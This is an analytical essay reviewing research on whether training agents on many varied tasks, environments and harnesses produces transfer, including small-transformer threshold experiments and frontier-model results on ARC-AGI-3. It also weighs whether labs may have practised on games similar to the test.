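Training on enough different tasks can turn a specialised model into a general learner. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained small transformers to continue sequences of ten symbols in which each symbol depends only on the one before. Each task is a different table of probabilities for which symbol follows another. A model can predict the next symbol by identifying which of its training tables produced the sequence, or by checking what followed the current symbol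 earlier in the sequence. The second method works for any table.

Models trained on fewer than about 94 tables memorised. Those trained on between 94 and about 7,000 learned the general method but eventually switched to memorising. Above 7,000, models should keep the general method however long training lasts, although this figure is extrapolated from how long the switch took with fewer tables.

Gibson and colleagues showed that the lower threshold depends on how quickly the model learns the general method compared with how quickly it memorises the tables. Slowing only the learning of the general method roughly doubled the threshold, and making memorising easier, by telling the model which table it was seeing, raised it about tenfold. Near the threshold, some of 64 models that differed only in their random starting weights learned the general method, while others never did. The upper threshold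 seems to depend on how many tables the network can store and retrieve. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) describes a similar sequence in models trained on artificial documents about a limited set of topics, with a general phase that lasts longer when there are more topics.

These results complicate the claim that extra training beyond the threshold only makes a model more general, which Wurgaft and colleagues dispute directly. In their regression experiments, models past the threshold kept getting closer to ridge regression, but they got closer to the memorising formula even faster. Both observations can be true, and the models were still improving at new tasks when training ended. But models past Raventós and colleagues' threshold may still be losing the general method, too slowly for the loss to be visible.

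Larger networks can memorise more, so they usually need more tasks before they generalise. In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026), the transition to generalisation moved from about 32 tasks to nearly 400 as the network became 16 times wider, though the effect was levelling off at the largest widths. The same experiments suggest that adding tasks matters mainly because it leaves less training data for each one. The range of tasks needed may depend less on model size, since Goddard and colleagues' 120° threshold was the same for networks with two, three and ten layers.

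### From regression to real work

All the tasks in each of these experiments share one form. The same short procedure solves every regression problem, and only the numbers differ. Solving a new one is therefore near transfer, like the transfer Harlow's monkeys showed. None of the experiments shows that a model trained on thousands of regression tasks gets better at anything else.

The prompt also contains everything the model needs, because sixteen examples are plenty for estimating eight numbers. Much of what real jobs require is specific knowledge that a handful of examples won't fully cover. After seeing sixteen completed tax returns, even an agent that learned perfectly from examples would get the seventeenth wrong if it involved a rule that hadn't come up.

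The full space of real tasks is also unknown. Goddard and colleagues could say that their models had covered 120° out of 180°, but nobody knows what fraction of office work a set of training environments covers, or whether two shops selling different goods count as one task or two. Raventós and colleagues point out that it is unclear how to divide ordinary text into tasks and count them.

The objection can go too far, because real skills overlap, and *DIVE*'s results suggest that variety helps agents for some of the same reasons. Large language models also learn many new tasks from a few examples in the prompt, though nobody explicitly trained them to do this. Pretraining must therefore have taken them past something like a threshold for at least some families of tasks. Whether RL on agent tasks can do the same for long, practical work is a separate question. RL may lead to more memorising,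 since agents often practise the same tasks many times.

If thresholds do exist for agents, they are most likely to be found within a family of similar tasks. A lab with 200 simulated web shops could train an agent on 180 of them, then double the training without adding any shops. If the agent's score on the other 20 rises, it is learning how to use shops in general. If that score falls while its score on the 180 improves, it is memorising the training shops, and the lab needs more shops or more varied ones. Raventós and colleagues used this test to find their threshold, and it doesn't require defining the space of all tasks.

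Thresholds would also make early measurements a poor guide to later transfer. Weak transfer from five environments could mean either that savings have reached a plateau or that the agents are far below a threshold. We can't tell from the laboratory results how many environments would be enough, because the thresholds range from under a hundred tasks to tens of thousands, depending on the set-up.

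Different families would probably cross their thresholds at different times, so average performance might improve smoothly even if each family improved suddenly. *Forge* (2026) trained language models by RL on optimisation puzzles and found that models trained on ten types of puzzle averaged 53.6 on outside tests, compared with 53.0 for three types, despite having less data per type. This 0.6-point gain is small, though the paper presents it as a striking benefit of variety. It is equally consistent with families crossing separate thresholds one after another and with there being no thresholds.

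Crossing a threshold on web-shop tasks would not by itself reduce the training needed to learn tax returns. Escape velocity across all work would require task families to share enough structure for a model to learn a method for learning new ones, much as the small transformers learned a method for regression. Kwon and colleagues' result suggests that the reduction in training would then depend on how much each new family has in common with the old ones, with no reduction for the parts that have nothing in common.

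## Does adding training environments widen what working agents can do?

Google's AI laboratory DeepMind trained its XLand agents (2021) on about 700,000 different games, such as hide and seek, in a simulated 3D world. With half an hour of extra training, they could learn unfamiliar games that agents starting from scratch didn't learn at all. DeepMind then trained a successor, AdA (2023), on a still larger range of tasks. Without extra training, AdA worked out the hidden rules of new problems within a few tries, about as quickly as people did. However, all the games took place in the same kind of world with the same controls, so these results provide little evidence about other kinds of work.

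### From office tasks to software

Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (*Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, 2026) trained a language model on 363 office-type tasks and tested it on outside benchmarks. The tasks fall into 27 categories and involve things such as spreadsheets, documents, calendars and web browsing, but no software engineering. A successful attempt typically takes 30 to 40 steps. The model is an open model from Alibaba with 122 billion weights, of which it uses about 10 billion at a time.

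At first the model rarely solved these tasks, even with four tries, so RL would have had little to reward. Mehta and colleagues therefore had another open model, Kimi K2.6, attempt the tasks first, and trained their own model to imitate 3,000 of Kimi's best attempts. Then they used RL on the same 363 tasks, giving partial credit for each requirement the agent met. An agent that met fewer than half the requirements could still earn up to 0.4 out of 1 for effort, which meant making several tool calls, using more than three different tools and finishing normally.

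| Test | What it covers | Before | After | Gain | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 unseen tasks from the same collection | Office work | 10.0 | 27.5 | 17.5 | (held-in gain) |
| Toolathlon | Long tasks with many applications | 22.2 | 31.8 | 9.6 | 0.55 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Fixing problems in software projects | 20.5 | 26.3 | 5.8 | 0.33 |
| τ²-Bench (from an earlier evaluation) | Customer service | 54.8 | 60.1 | 5.3 | 0.30 |
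| BFCL-V4 | Calling software functions correctly | 55.7 | 59.2 | 3.5 | 0.20 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | Work on a command line | 44.9 | 47.7 | 2.8 | 0.16 |

The average outside gain is 5.4 points, which gives a transfer ratio of 0.31. That is nearly four times the ratio of about 0.08 that Xi and colleagues found for agents trained in a single environment.

The variety of tasks may have helped, but comparing these ratios doesn't show that it did. The newer model's ratio is higher mainly because it gained less than half as many points as Xi and colleagues' larger model on the kind of task it trained on (the held-in gain). Its gain on tasks unlike those it trained on was about 1.6 times as large, which raised the ratio less. The held-in gain is also imprecise, since it amounts to solving 11 of 40 tasks instead of 4. Solving two more tasks would have lowered the average ratio to 0.24, and solving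 two fewer would have raised it to 0.43.

The newer model is also about 17 times larger, and it was trained with a teacher model, Kimi K2.6. It may have picked up ways of working from the teacher that help with almost any task, regardless of how varied the training tasks were. The highest ratio, for Toolathlon, probably reflects the nearest transfer, because Mehta and colleagues took inspiration for their tasks from that benchmark and reused some of its tools. They ran the full training only once, so nobody knows how much the results would vary between runs. They also work for Surge AI, which sells training data and therefore benefits from results like these.

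An earlier experiment at the same company is the best reason not to credit the variety of tasks for the transfer. In *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) used RL to train an even larger model in just one environment, a simulated computer-parts shop where the agent handles customer support. The model gained 11.4 points on held-out support tasks, 7.4 on the retail part of τ²-Bench, 6.8 on Toolathlon and 4.5 on part of BFCL. The gains on the other three benchmarks were therefore 0.40 to 0.65 times the gain on held-out support tasks, a higher ratio than most of the results from 27 categories. The retail gain may partly reflect how similar customer service is in the two shops, but similarity is a less likely explanation for the gain on Toolathlon, which covers 32 different applications.

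Mehta and colleagues ran a second and third round of RL on the same 363 tasks, and the model got worse. They interpret this as overfitting, which would mean the model needed more varied tasks. But its reward on the training tasks also fell, and overfitting should have raised it. The training may instead have become unstable.

### Do working habits travel further than knowledge?

The gains in software engineering are the most surprising, since none of the training tasks involved it. Mehta and colleagues compared how the model worked before and after training on the same 731 SWE-Bench Pro tasks:

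| On SWE-Bench Pro | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that ran a formal test | 37.5% | 73.3% |
| Retrieved information that repeated earlier lookups | 22.5% | 14.3% |
| Average lines of code added | 416 | 112 |
| Average number of lookups | 25.6 | 23.9 |
| Tasks solved | 20.5% | 26.3% |

The model seems to have learned to check its work, which for software means running tests. Individual office tasks show a similar change. When asked to catalogue a library, the untrained model listed only 44 of the books, reread its own file and declared the catalogue complete. The trained model compared two views of the workbook and confirmed that both listed the same 347 authors before continuing.

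Such a habit can spread because, like carelessness or deceptiveness, it takes little knowledge of the new task. The model had probably learned in pretraining how to run tests and only needed to do it more often. In Thorndike and Woodworth's terms, checking is an element that spreadsheet work and programming share. But a failed test shows only that something is wrong. The agent has to understand the program to fix it, which may be why testing rose by 36 percentage points and success by only 6.

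Some of the gains may simply come from the model giving up less often, since the effort reward encouraged it to use tools and finish. In an earlier evaluation, it went from solving none of Toolathlon's office tasks to solving 16.5 percent. Mehta and colleagues didn't train a version without the effort reward. That reward didn't target testing or writing shorter code, but the model could have picked up both habits by imitating Kimi K2.6.

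So working habits seem to transfer to tasks quite different from those in training. It is harder to say whether they transfer further than knowledge does, because the experiment has no comparable measure of knowledge. The model learned about spreadsheets and calendars, but nobody tested whether this knowledge helped it with software.

### Curves for the number of environments

Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, count an environment as new only if the agent has different actions available, its actions have different effects, or it gets different observations or feedback. By this definition, two web shops that sell different goods but take the same commands are one environment with two sets of tasks. Zhang and colleagues argue that agents need new environments, not just new tasks, to learn to cope with changed rules, but they offer no experiment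 to prove this. Their definition is still useful for judging how varied a training set is, because a thousand environments may include many near-copies.

Good environments take a long time to build by hand, so several research teams now have language models write them. In *EnvScaler*, Song, Chang and colleagues (2026) generated 191 environments for about a dollar each. Every environment is a small program with its own data, rules and about 19 tools. The researchers then trained small Qwen models on another model's attempts in up to 140 of the environments.

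In *Agent-World*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) used up to 1,978 training environments, with data that an AI agent had collected from the web. In *ToolSpace*, Dong, Sun and colleagues (2026) used records of real tool use to build 804 environments, including versions of Gmail and Slack. They trained a model with 35 billion weights on a sixteenth of these environments, then an eighth, and so on.

| Study and test | Environments | Held-out score | Shape of the curve |
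|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues, tool use over several turns | 0 to 140 | 25 to 35 | Steepest up to 20, then flatter but still rising |
| *Agent-World*, average of four tests | 0 to 1,978 | 18 to 39 | Steep up to 500, then flatter |
| *ToolSpace*, office workflows | About 50 to 804 | 9 to 46 | Jumps from 9 to 34 at about 100, then gains about 4 points per doubling |
| *ToolSpace*, banking | 0 to 804 | 9 to 34 | Rises slowly to 20 at about 400, then jumps |

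If each new environment made it easier to learn from the next, these curves should eventually bend upwards, but three of the four flatten. Even a curve that gains a steady 4 points per doubling of environments is flattening, because each doubling takes twice as many new environments as the one before.

The steep early rise in these curves is only partly due to the variety of environments. The first two curves start from a model without any of this training, so the early gains include what the model would learn from almost any agent tasks, such as how to write a valid tool call. Song and colleagues' models with fewer environments also had fewer examples to imitate, so their curve reflects the amount of training as well as its variety. In *Agent-World*, about half of the average gain comes from one of the four tests, web search, where the score rose from 7 to 47.

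The half of the environments added last probably included some that teach much of what banking requires. That would explain the late jump in banking more simply than a threshold of the kind researchers found in tiny models, although the jump looks like one. Dong and colleagues also trained a model on a sixteenth of their examples, apparently drawn from the whole collection of environments. It scored 20.6 on banking, slightly more than the 19.6 that the model reached with half the environments. On office workflows, training on a sixteenth of the examples gave a score of 25.2, while training on a sixteenth of the environments gave only 9.2. A wider range of environments clearly helps here, but perhaps because it is more likely to include something close to the test.

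Two experiments suggest that gains don't depend only on how close the training environments are to the test. Song and colleagues sorted their environments by how similar the topics and tools were to a test's. Training on the least similar half helped about as much as training on the most similar half. Dong and colleagues compared training on the most relevant half of their environments with training on a random half and found differences of at most 1.7 points on four tests. This is weaker evidence, because a random half still contains many relevant environments and banking isn't among the four tests. Even Song and colleagues' least similar environments share a format with the others, because the same process generated them all.

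Training in a wide range of environments doesn't always help an agent with tasks very different from those it trained on. *Agent-World* reports that a model trained on Song and colleagues' environments did worse on two coding benchmarks than it had before that training. *Agent-World*'s own model improved on both.

A lab can add the environments its agent needs most instead of adding them at random. *Agent-World* used an AI agent to study the failures of its 14-billion-weight model and generate new training tasks to address them. The model's score on a set of database tasks rose from 29.5 to 36.3 after one round and to 38.1 after a second. The same procedure raised a weaker model's score from 9.5 to 13.9 and then to 15.1. For both models, the second round added only about a quarter as much as the first.

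### Calling tools and combining them

Dong and colleagues think that earlier collections of environments mostly taught models the form of tool calls, such as which arguments to give, and not how to combine tools. They compared several versions of the same 8-billion-weight Qwen model:

| Training environments | Function calling (BFCL V4) | Office workflows (AutomationBench) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.8 | 0.0 |
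| Song and colleagues | 47.5 | 0.0 |
| *Agent-World* | 49.0 | 0.3 |
| *ToolSpace* | 65.3 | 32.3 |

In the older collections, each practice task stays within one environment. The agent learns to search a mailbox or a sales database, but never has to find a customer's name in an email and then look it up in the database. Dong and colleagues searched their records for places where one call used the result of another, or changed something that the next call depended on. They chained such calls and had a language model write a task that each chain would solve. About two-thirds of the longer examples involve at least two environments.

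The table probably overstates the new method's advantage. Kimi K3, a very large model, supplied the examples for *ToolSpace*, while Song and colleagues used a teacher with only 30 billion weights. The new 8-billion-weight model also scored only 10.3 on banking, against 7.2 for the one trained on Song and colleagues' environments, and both scored zero on legal work. Dong and colleagues' larger model allows a fairer comparison. Its score on office workflows fell from 45.8 to 37.8 when a language model guessed which tools belong together, instead of the researchers taking the links from real use. How tasks combine tools therefore seems to matter, but less than the table suggests.

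Combining tools is still hard for much stronger models. Dong and colleagues made a version of AutomationBench whose tasks involve more environments and many more tool calls. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 59.2 on the original and 26.3 on the new version.

Most of what these models learned came from imitation. The 35-billion-parameter model averaged 23.0 on seven tests before training, 41.0 after imitating Kimi K3's successful attempts, and 43.2 after RL. In Song and colleagues' experiment, imitation supplied about three-quarters of the 4-billion-parameter model's gain on tool use over several turns. The curves are therefore better evidence of how widely learning from a teacher's example carries over than of how widely practice for reward does. Imitation can't explain all of the improvement, since the largest *ToolSpace* model ended up with a higher average than its teacher, 56.6 against 49.7. But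 that model started at 44.6, and its training used only the teacher's successes.

### More variety for the same amount of practice

Adding environments usually increases the total amount of practice too. In *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data*, Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separated the two by using RL to train models on the same number of problems. One model got 20,000 problems of a single kind, writing a program that produces given outputs. Another got 5,000 of these and 5,000 each of three other kinds: predicting a program's output, finding an input that produces a given output, and finding an input that makes a program fail a test.

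The model trained on the mixture did clearly better in maths, which neither model had practised. On coding tests, it was slightly less likely to succeed on its first try but more likely to succeed at least once in ten tries. Adding more ordinary coding problems helped much less. When Sancaktar and colleagues increased the number from 25,000 to 81,000, performance levelled off early with both amounts. This is good evidence that variety helps in itself, although maths is an easy test because scores improve after training on almost anything.

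Researchers can also vary the harness instead of the tasks. The harness is the software around a model that feeds it observations, stores its memory and carries out its actions. In *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Bai, Song and colleagues (2026) split a harness into five parts: instructions, tools, observations, memory and working procedure. They made three versions of each part, which gives 3⁵ = 243 possible harnesses. In one version of the tools, for example, the names are meaningless and some of the tools do nothing.

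Training on all of them would spread the practice thinly, so Bai and colleagues chose a smaller set in which every pairing of versions from two different parts appears equally often. Two parts with three versions each have 3 × 3 = 9 pairings, so the number of harnesses has to be a multiple of 9. A known result about such designs also requires at least

1 + 5 × (3 − 1) = 11

harnesses, which rules out 9 and makes 18 the smallest possible number. With the same total amount of RL each time, a 4-billion-weight model got these scores on workspace tasks:

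| Harnesses in training | Score in 18 unseen harnesses | Score in Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| No RL | 18.1 | 33.9 |
| 1 | 37.3 | 39.0 |
| 3 | 48.8 | 43.8 |
| 18, chosen at random | 47.9 | 42.8 |
| 18, balanced | 52.8 | 45.4 |

Claude Code is Anthropic's own harness for its models, and the researchers didn't use it in training. Scores rose quickly up to three training harnesses and more slowly up to 18. They fell when training used all 243, even though these included the harnesses used in the test. Training on 18 random harnesses gave slightly lower scores than training on three well-chosen ones. Scores probably fell at 243 because the training budget was fixed, which left little practice for each combination. Tiny models failed in a similar way when a few regression tasks covered too wide a range. With more training, 243 harnesses might work better than 18.

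The results for a larger model, with 30 billion weights, show how much skill can depend on the harness. After training in a single harness, the model scored 59.8 in that harness but 48.1 in unseen ones, a drop similar to the trouble the market children in Kolkata had with school tests. After training in 18 harnesses, it scored 58.6 in unseen ones, which closed nearly all of the gap, and its score in the first harness barely changed, at 59.6.

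Training in varied harnesses also seems to have improved the smaller and larger models' working habits. Bai and colleagues found the biggest improvements in keeping track of progress, following the required procedure and recovering from errors, and less improvement in reading observations. Most of this is transfer to a new format, because the tests involve much the same kinds of work as the training tasks. On a harder set of professional tasks, the smaller model's average score in unseen harnesses rose only from 7.2 to 13.6 after training in varied harnesses, compared with 10.2 after training in one.

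The four studies of generated environments and harnesses aren't fully independent. Ji-Rong Wen of Renmin University co-authored all of them, and each tests a method its authors developed. Sancaktar and colleagues, who worked with Meta, provide separate evidence that variety helps, but they compared only two levels of variety, one kind of problem and four, so their results can't show whether the benefit grows steadily or levels off as variety increases.

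## How do the strongest models do on tasks built to be unfamiliar?

Researchers who train small models know which environments they used, so they can tell which tests were held out of training. Outsiders can't tell this for the strongest commercial models, because the leading labs don't publish what they train on. A tester can instead write new tasks, keep them secret and make them as unlike existing ones as possible. The ARC Prize Foundation, which the AI researcher François Chollet co-founded, did this with ARC-AGI-3, a collection of 135 small video games that it launched in March 2026.

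### Games without instructions

Each game takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player can press a few keys and sometimes click on a cell, but has to find out what these actions do and how to win. Later levels combine rules from earlier ones. In one game, the player must turn a bucket the right way and then dip it in paint to copy a pattern. Models receive the grid as text, with a short prompt that contains little more than an instruction to play the game and win.

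ARC-AGI-3 gives models a chance to learn the new task, as Bransford and Schwartz recommended for people. All of this learning happens in context.

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains how the designers tried to make outside knowledge useless in its games. The games contain no words, numbers or conventions such as green for "go", and rely only on basic ideas, for instance that objects hold together and can bounce. The designers also considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate programs combined.

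Anyone can play 25 of the games. The foundation keeps 55 hidden for testing commercial models and another 55 for a competition. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and mostly work by different rules, which limits how much a model can gain by practising on the public games.

Models score points for using few actions:

level score = (human actions ÷ model's actions)²

The human figure is the median among people who completed the level the first time they played the game. Under ARC Prize's current rules, a model that needs twice as many actions as people gets 25 percent for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1 percent. The ratio in brackets can't exceed 1.15, and level 5 counts five times as much as level 1. Suppose people need 10 actions for each of five levels, and a model finishes the first three in 10, 20 and 40 actions before getting stuck. Its score for the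 game is

(1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.0625) ÷ (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5) ≈ 11 percent

Most people would score well below 100 percent. The foundation calls the games 100 percent solvable by humans, meaning only that at least two of the ten or so people who tried each game finished it. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports 342 attempts at the public games, of which 145, or 42 percent, succeeded.

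### From below 1 percent to 100 percent

At launch, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest on the hidden games, with 0.5 percent. Its successor, Opus 4.7, scored 0.18 percent, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 percent. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize went through 160 replays to find out why. The models often noticed what a key did but not what it was for. They also mistook the games for ones they knew, such as Tetris, Sokoban or Breakout, and wasted moves on rules that didn't apply. People also tend to search their memory by surface features, as the tumour problem experiments showed.

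A model could win a level without understanding it. In one game, Opus 4.7 won the first level in 37 actions even though it had wrongly inferred that a click teleported its character. The second level required pushing things and matching shapes, and the model never recovered from its mistake.

In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent on ARC-AGI-3. This puzzled OpenAI because the same model had solved well-known open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed much of the low score to the foundation's harness. After every move, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning, so the model had to work out the game again from a record of its moves and some brief notes. When the record grew too long, the harness also dropped the oldest moves.

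OpenAI changed both settings. The model now kept its reasoning, and it received a summary when the history became too long (OpenAI calls this compaction). Its score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48 percent.

GPT-6 Astra followed in September. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it scored up to 62.7 percent on the hidden games in the foundation's standard harness and up to 99.9 percent in one that keeps its reasoning and uses compaction. By November, other companies had caught up. ARC Prize's *Results* also lists many models that are still far behind, and their scores on ARC-AGI-2, an older test made of static grid puzzles:

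| Model (company) | Listed in 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 (OpenAI) | November | 95.8% | 100.0% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | November | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | November | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Anthropic) | September | 83.9% | 72.4% |
| Inkling 2 Small (Thinking Machines) | November | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (DeepSeek) | October | 78.1% | 5.8% |
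| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | September | 61.4% | 10.1% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (Anthropic) | October | 61.3% | 2.8% |
| Muse Spark Open (Meta) | October | 57.5% | 0.4% |

The list gives one score per model. GPT-6's score is 99.95 percent, which can't come from the standard harness, so other scores near the top may also depend on the companies' own settings.

Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small are only two points apart on the static puzzles but 70 points apart on the games. Evidently, a model can be good at finding the rule behind a few finished examples without being good at finding rules by trying things out. The two tests share the same designers, coloured grids and ban on outside knowledge, so the gap is a fairly striking failure of transfer, or at least a sign that some models were trained heavily on the static puzzles.

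### How Astra played

While playing, Astra invented a shorthand for each game. One note, less than a line long, recorded the turn number, its character's coordinates, and that the character was facing west and carrying nothing. Another listed a sequence of changes to make to two moving parts and the final length of each. Earlier models also took notes, but ARC Prize found Astra's unusually precise and dense.

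These notes resemble schemas, except that most of them describe a single game rather than a kind of problem. They helped Astra carry rules from one level to the next. Nobody has reported whether playing one game made Astra faster at the next game, which would test savings more directly.

A third harness let Astra run its own code, and Astra wrote small programs for each game. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added one for combat and another to predict where patrols would go. Results from this harness are a better guide to what an agent could do at work than to how it compares with people, because the human testers had no computer to write programs on.

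The amount of reasoning Astra did before each move mattered a great deal in the standard harness and hardly at all when it kept its reasoning:

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Cost | Score, reasoning kept and compaction on | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,100 | 98.6% | $17,300 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,700 | 99.9% | $18,800 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,200 | 98.0% | $21,300 |
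| None | 35.2% | $49,800 | 96.7% | $23,500 |

Oddly, in the standard harness Astra did better with no private reasoning than with a little, possibly because it then did its thinking in its visible replies, which the harness kept. More reasoning tended to make the whole test cheaper, perhaps because Astra wasted fewer moves.

The best run cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or $342 a game. The foundation paid people about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 if they solved it. Since 42 percent of attempts at the public games succeeded, it paid about $35 for each solved game. Astra therefore cost roughly ten times as much as a person, though the gap is probably smaller on the hidden games, which people find harder.

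### Did the models become better learners?

The simplest explanation for these scores is that the strongest models have become much better at learning unfamiliar tasks. Another is that the scoring formula made modest progress look dramatic. The models may also have had better harnesses or have practiced on similar games.

In *momom2's shortform*, a forum user compares the method to p-hacking, which means trying analyses until one gives the desired result. In the user's view, the foundation chose a formula that guarantees people a high score and gives almost no credit for playing slightly worse than they do. The criticism of the human figure is largely right, because "100 percent" describes what a few people achieved on each game, and the comparison includes only people who got through the level.

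The formula doesn't explain why models scored so low at launch, though. According to the *ARC-AGI-3* paper, testers stop a model once it has used five times as many actions as the human baseline on a level, so any level it completes has a ratio of at least 0.2. Squaring 0.2 divides it by five, so removing the square could at most multiply a score by five. Opus 4.6 would have scored 2.5 percent at best.

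The later jump also remains large without the square. GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent would become at most 28 percent (the square root of 0.078 is 0.28), and only if it had finished every level with about 3.6 times as many actions as people. Astra's 62.7 percent in the standard harness couldn't fall below about 54 percent, because the ratio can't exceed 1.15. So the unsquared score at least roughly doubled in two months, even on the assumptions least favourable to Astra. ARC Prize also made its scoring more generous by replacing the second-best player with the median one as the baseline and raising the cap, but its *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) dates this to April, before either result, and ARC Prize estimates that it added only half a point.

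Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. Another weakness of this comparison is that it counts only actions in the game, so a model can reason at length before each move without losing points. People earned a bonus for finishing games within a 90-minute session, which gave them a reason to try things quickly instead of thinking carefully about every key press. The result shows that Astra can master a game with little experience of it, but not how much reasoning it needs to do so.

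The harness clearly affects the score. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* argues that only the 62.7 percent is a fair measure of the model's progress. The standard harness is better for comparing models, since they all play under the same conditions. But the other harness is fairer for comparing Astra with people, because people remember what they worked out on earlier moves. Taking that memory away is a bit like taking away the Delhi schoolchildren's pen and paper, which also made scores drop sharply.

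Memory alone isn't enough to win the games. With much the same settings, GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 38.3 percent on the public games, while Astra scored 99.9 percent on the harder hidden ones. So Astra, the newer model, did far better in both kinds of harness.

By contrast, a harness built with particular games in mind may help only where its strategy fits. In early tests, researchers designed harnesses around three of the public games. With one of these harnesses, Opus 4.6's score rose from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of another public game but stayed at 0 on a third game.

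### Practice on similar games

The most serious alternative explanation is that the labs trained their models on games like those in the test. A lab could do this without seeing the hidden games by having a model write thousands of small grid games, keeping those that a program can check, and training on them.

The foundation believes that something like this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether or not the labs intended it. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt contained only grids of numbers and didn't mention ARC. But in its reasoning, the model called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colours ARC puzzles use for those numbers. This is good evidence that the model had seen such puzzles in training. It is weaker evidence of deliberate practice, because the puzzles have been public for years and people discuss them online.

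Nobody has reported a similar clue for Astra. Models from three companies went from low scores to over 97 percent within months of the public games' release, which is somewhat suspicious. But the same models also improved quickly in mathematics and programming, as one would expect if their general ability had risen. Claude Haiku 5.5's low score is also slight evidence against the suspicion that models practiced on similar games, because Anthropic could have given its small model the same practice games as its large ones, though a small model might not have benefited much from them.

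If the labs did train on such games, the scores would still reflect a real skill. A model that had practised ten thousand grid games could have learned a general method for working out their rules, much as Raventós and colleagues' small transformers learned one for regression. Its success on the hidden games would then be near transfer, and a forecaster could infer little from it about how well the model would prepare tax returns.

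The foundation's own *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) had argued that the reasoning of frontier models is limited to areas where their training gave them enough knowledge. Either Astra's score refutes this, or Astra's training covered such games. The foundation calls the result "meaningful progress towards generalization" but doesn't consider Astra an artificial general intelligence, because the games are closed worlds with fixed rules and goals.

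The strongest models have probably become much better at learning the rules of small, closed environments by acting in them. Only the labs know how much of that ability came from practice on similar environments.

### Claude, Pokémon and undisclosed training data

Anthropic's Claude has played Pokémon on a public video stream, and newer versions have played it better. In an online discussion, one commenter offered this as an example of transfer, assuming Anthropic hadn't trained Claude on the game. Another suspected that labs train on every widely discussed test, and pointed out that training on Pokémon would have been easy because an elaborate harness for playing it already existed. This commenter was willing to reconsider if Anthropic explicitly denied doing so. The first commenter then found a statement on the stream's page that Anthropic had never trained Claude to play any Pokémon game.

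If that is accurate, Pokémon is a held-out task, but it is hardly an unfamiliar one. The web is full of walkthroughs, and Claude probably read many of them in pretraining. Claude may also have practised other games with maps, menus and turn-based battles, since the denial doesn't rule that out. Some of the improvement may have come from abilities that many kinds of training would strengthen, such as reading a screen and keeping useful notes.

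New games avoid part of this problem. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol won a randomised daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, which came out after the model's knowledge cutoff. Its training data can't have included a guide to that game, though it could have included plenty about the first Slay the Spire. One win in a sequel is encouraging evidence of near transfer.

Outsiders can't tell how far a test is from a model's training, because they can describe the test in detail but not the thousands of environments the lab may have used. So they can't calculate a transfer ratio, which requires knowing which training tasks belong in the denominator and how much the model gained on them. Suppose a model's score on a set of hidden games rises by 60 points. This would be one of the most impressive cases of far transfer on record if the lab had trained the model only on maths and office software, but an ordinary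 case of near transfer if the training included thousands of generated puzzle games.

Keeping test items secret stops a model from memorising answers, but not from practising tasks of the same kind. The secrecy is also incomplete, because testing commercial models requires the foundation to send its games to the companies' servers. The foundation acknowledges a small risk of leaks, so it guards the competition games more tightly. Its rule for spotting games that are too similar would be a good way to measure distance from training, but it can apply the rule only to games it can see.

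Labs keep their training environments secret mostly for commercial reasons, since competitors could use a list of them to decide what to build. Without such a list, sceptics and optimists can't settle whether a good result comes from generalisation or from undisclosed practice on similar tasks.

### Uneven results at real work

GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon both scored almost perfectly on ARC-AGI-3, but they did much worse on Agents' Last Exam, a set of 122 knowledge-work tasks. Snorkel AI's *Knowledge Work* lists a pass rate of 42.6 percent for GPT-6 Astra and 45.9 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon, the leader.

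The games and the professional tasks differ in more than familiarity. The foundation kept only games that members of the public could solve in about 20 minutes, while professional tasks can be difficult even for people who do them for a living. Like the regression problems, a game also contains everything needed to solve it, whereas an agent doing someone's accounts can't discover a tax rule by experimenting.

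Agents' success rates also vary by task within a single company. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how often the company's coding agents completed work that its researchers had given them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that between August and mid-October, agents succeeded without human help in 79 percent of cases when monitoring training runs for problems, but in only 25 percent when writing code to run finished models and serve them to users.

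A summary in Udinmwen (2026), *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, calls the second figure a 75 percent failure rate. That is a little harsh, because a task didn't count as a success if a researcher had to step in once, even if the agent did most of the work.

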